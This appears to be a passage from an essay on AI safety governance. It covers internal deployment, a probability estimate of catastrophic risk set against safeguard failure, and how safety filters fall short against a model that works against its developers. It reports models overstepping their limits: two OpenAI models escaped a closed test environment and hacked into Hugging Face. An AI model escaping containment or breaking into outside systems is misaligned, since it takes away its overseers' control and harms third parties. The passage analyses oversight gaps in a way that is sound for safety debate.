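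Anthropic's point about internal models is sound, though it is also convenient for a company that sells access to models. In July OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, as Spencer Fane recounts. A safeguard required only for public release would not have prevented this. A company whose staff use a powerful model for real work has in effect deployed it, without the outside scrutiny that a release brings.

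If a model is safe mainly because it can't yet do much harm, that safety can disappear within one generation of models. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model is able to cause a catastrophe and would try to, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it. The risk is then 1%. If a more powerful model has a 20% chance of being able and willing to cause a catastrophe, and the safeguards stay the same, the risk rises to 10%. To bring it back to 1%, the company would have to cut the safeguards' chance of failure to 5%, and it would need a way to measure that improvement before relying on it.

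Fable's filters would do little about this risk, because Anthropic designed them to stop human attackers rather than a model that acts against its developers' wishes. The danger from attackers is easier to test, and it caused the government to step in. But Mills's sources say that people's control over AI is falling further behind its power. A company under pressure to release could satisfy every condition that officials know how to check without showing that it can control its model.
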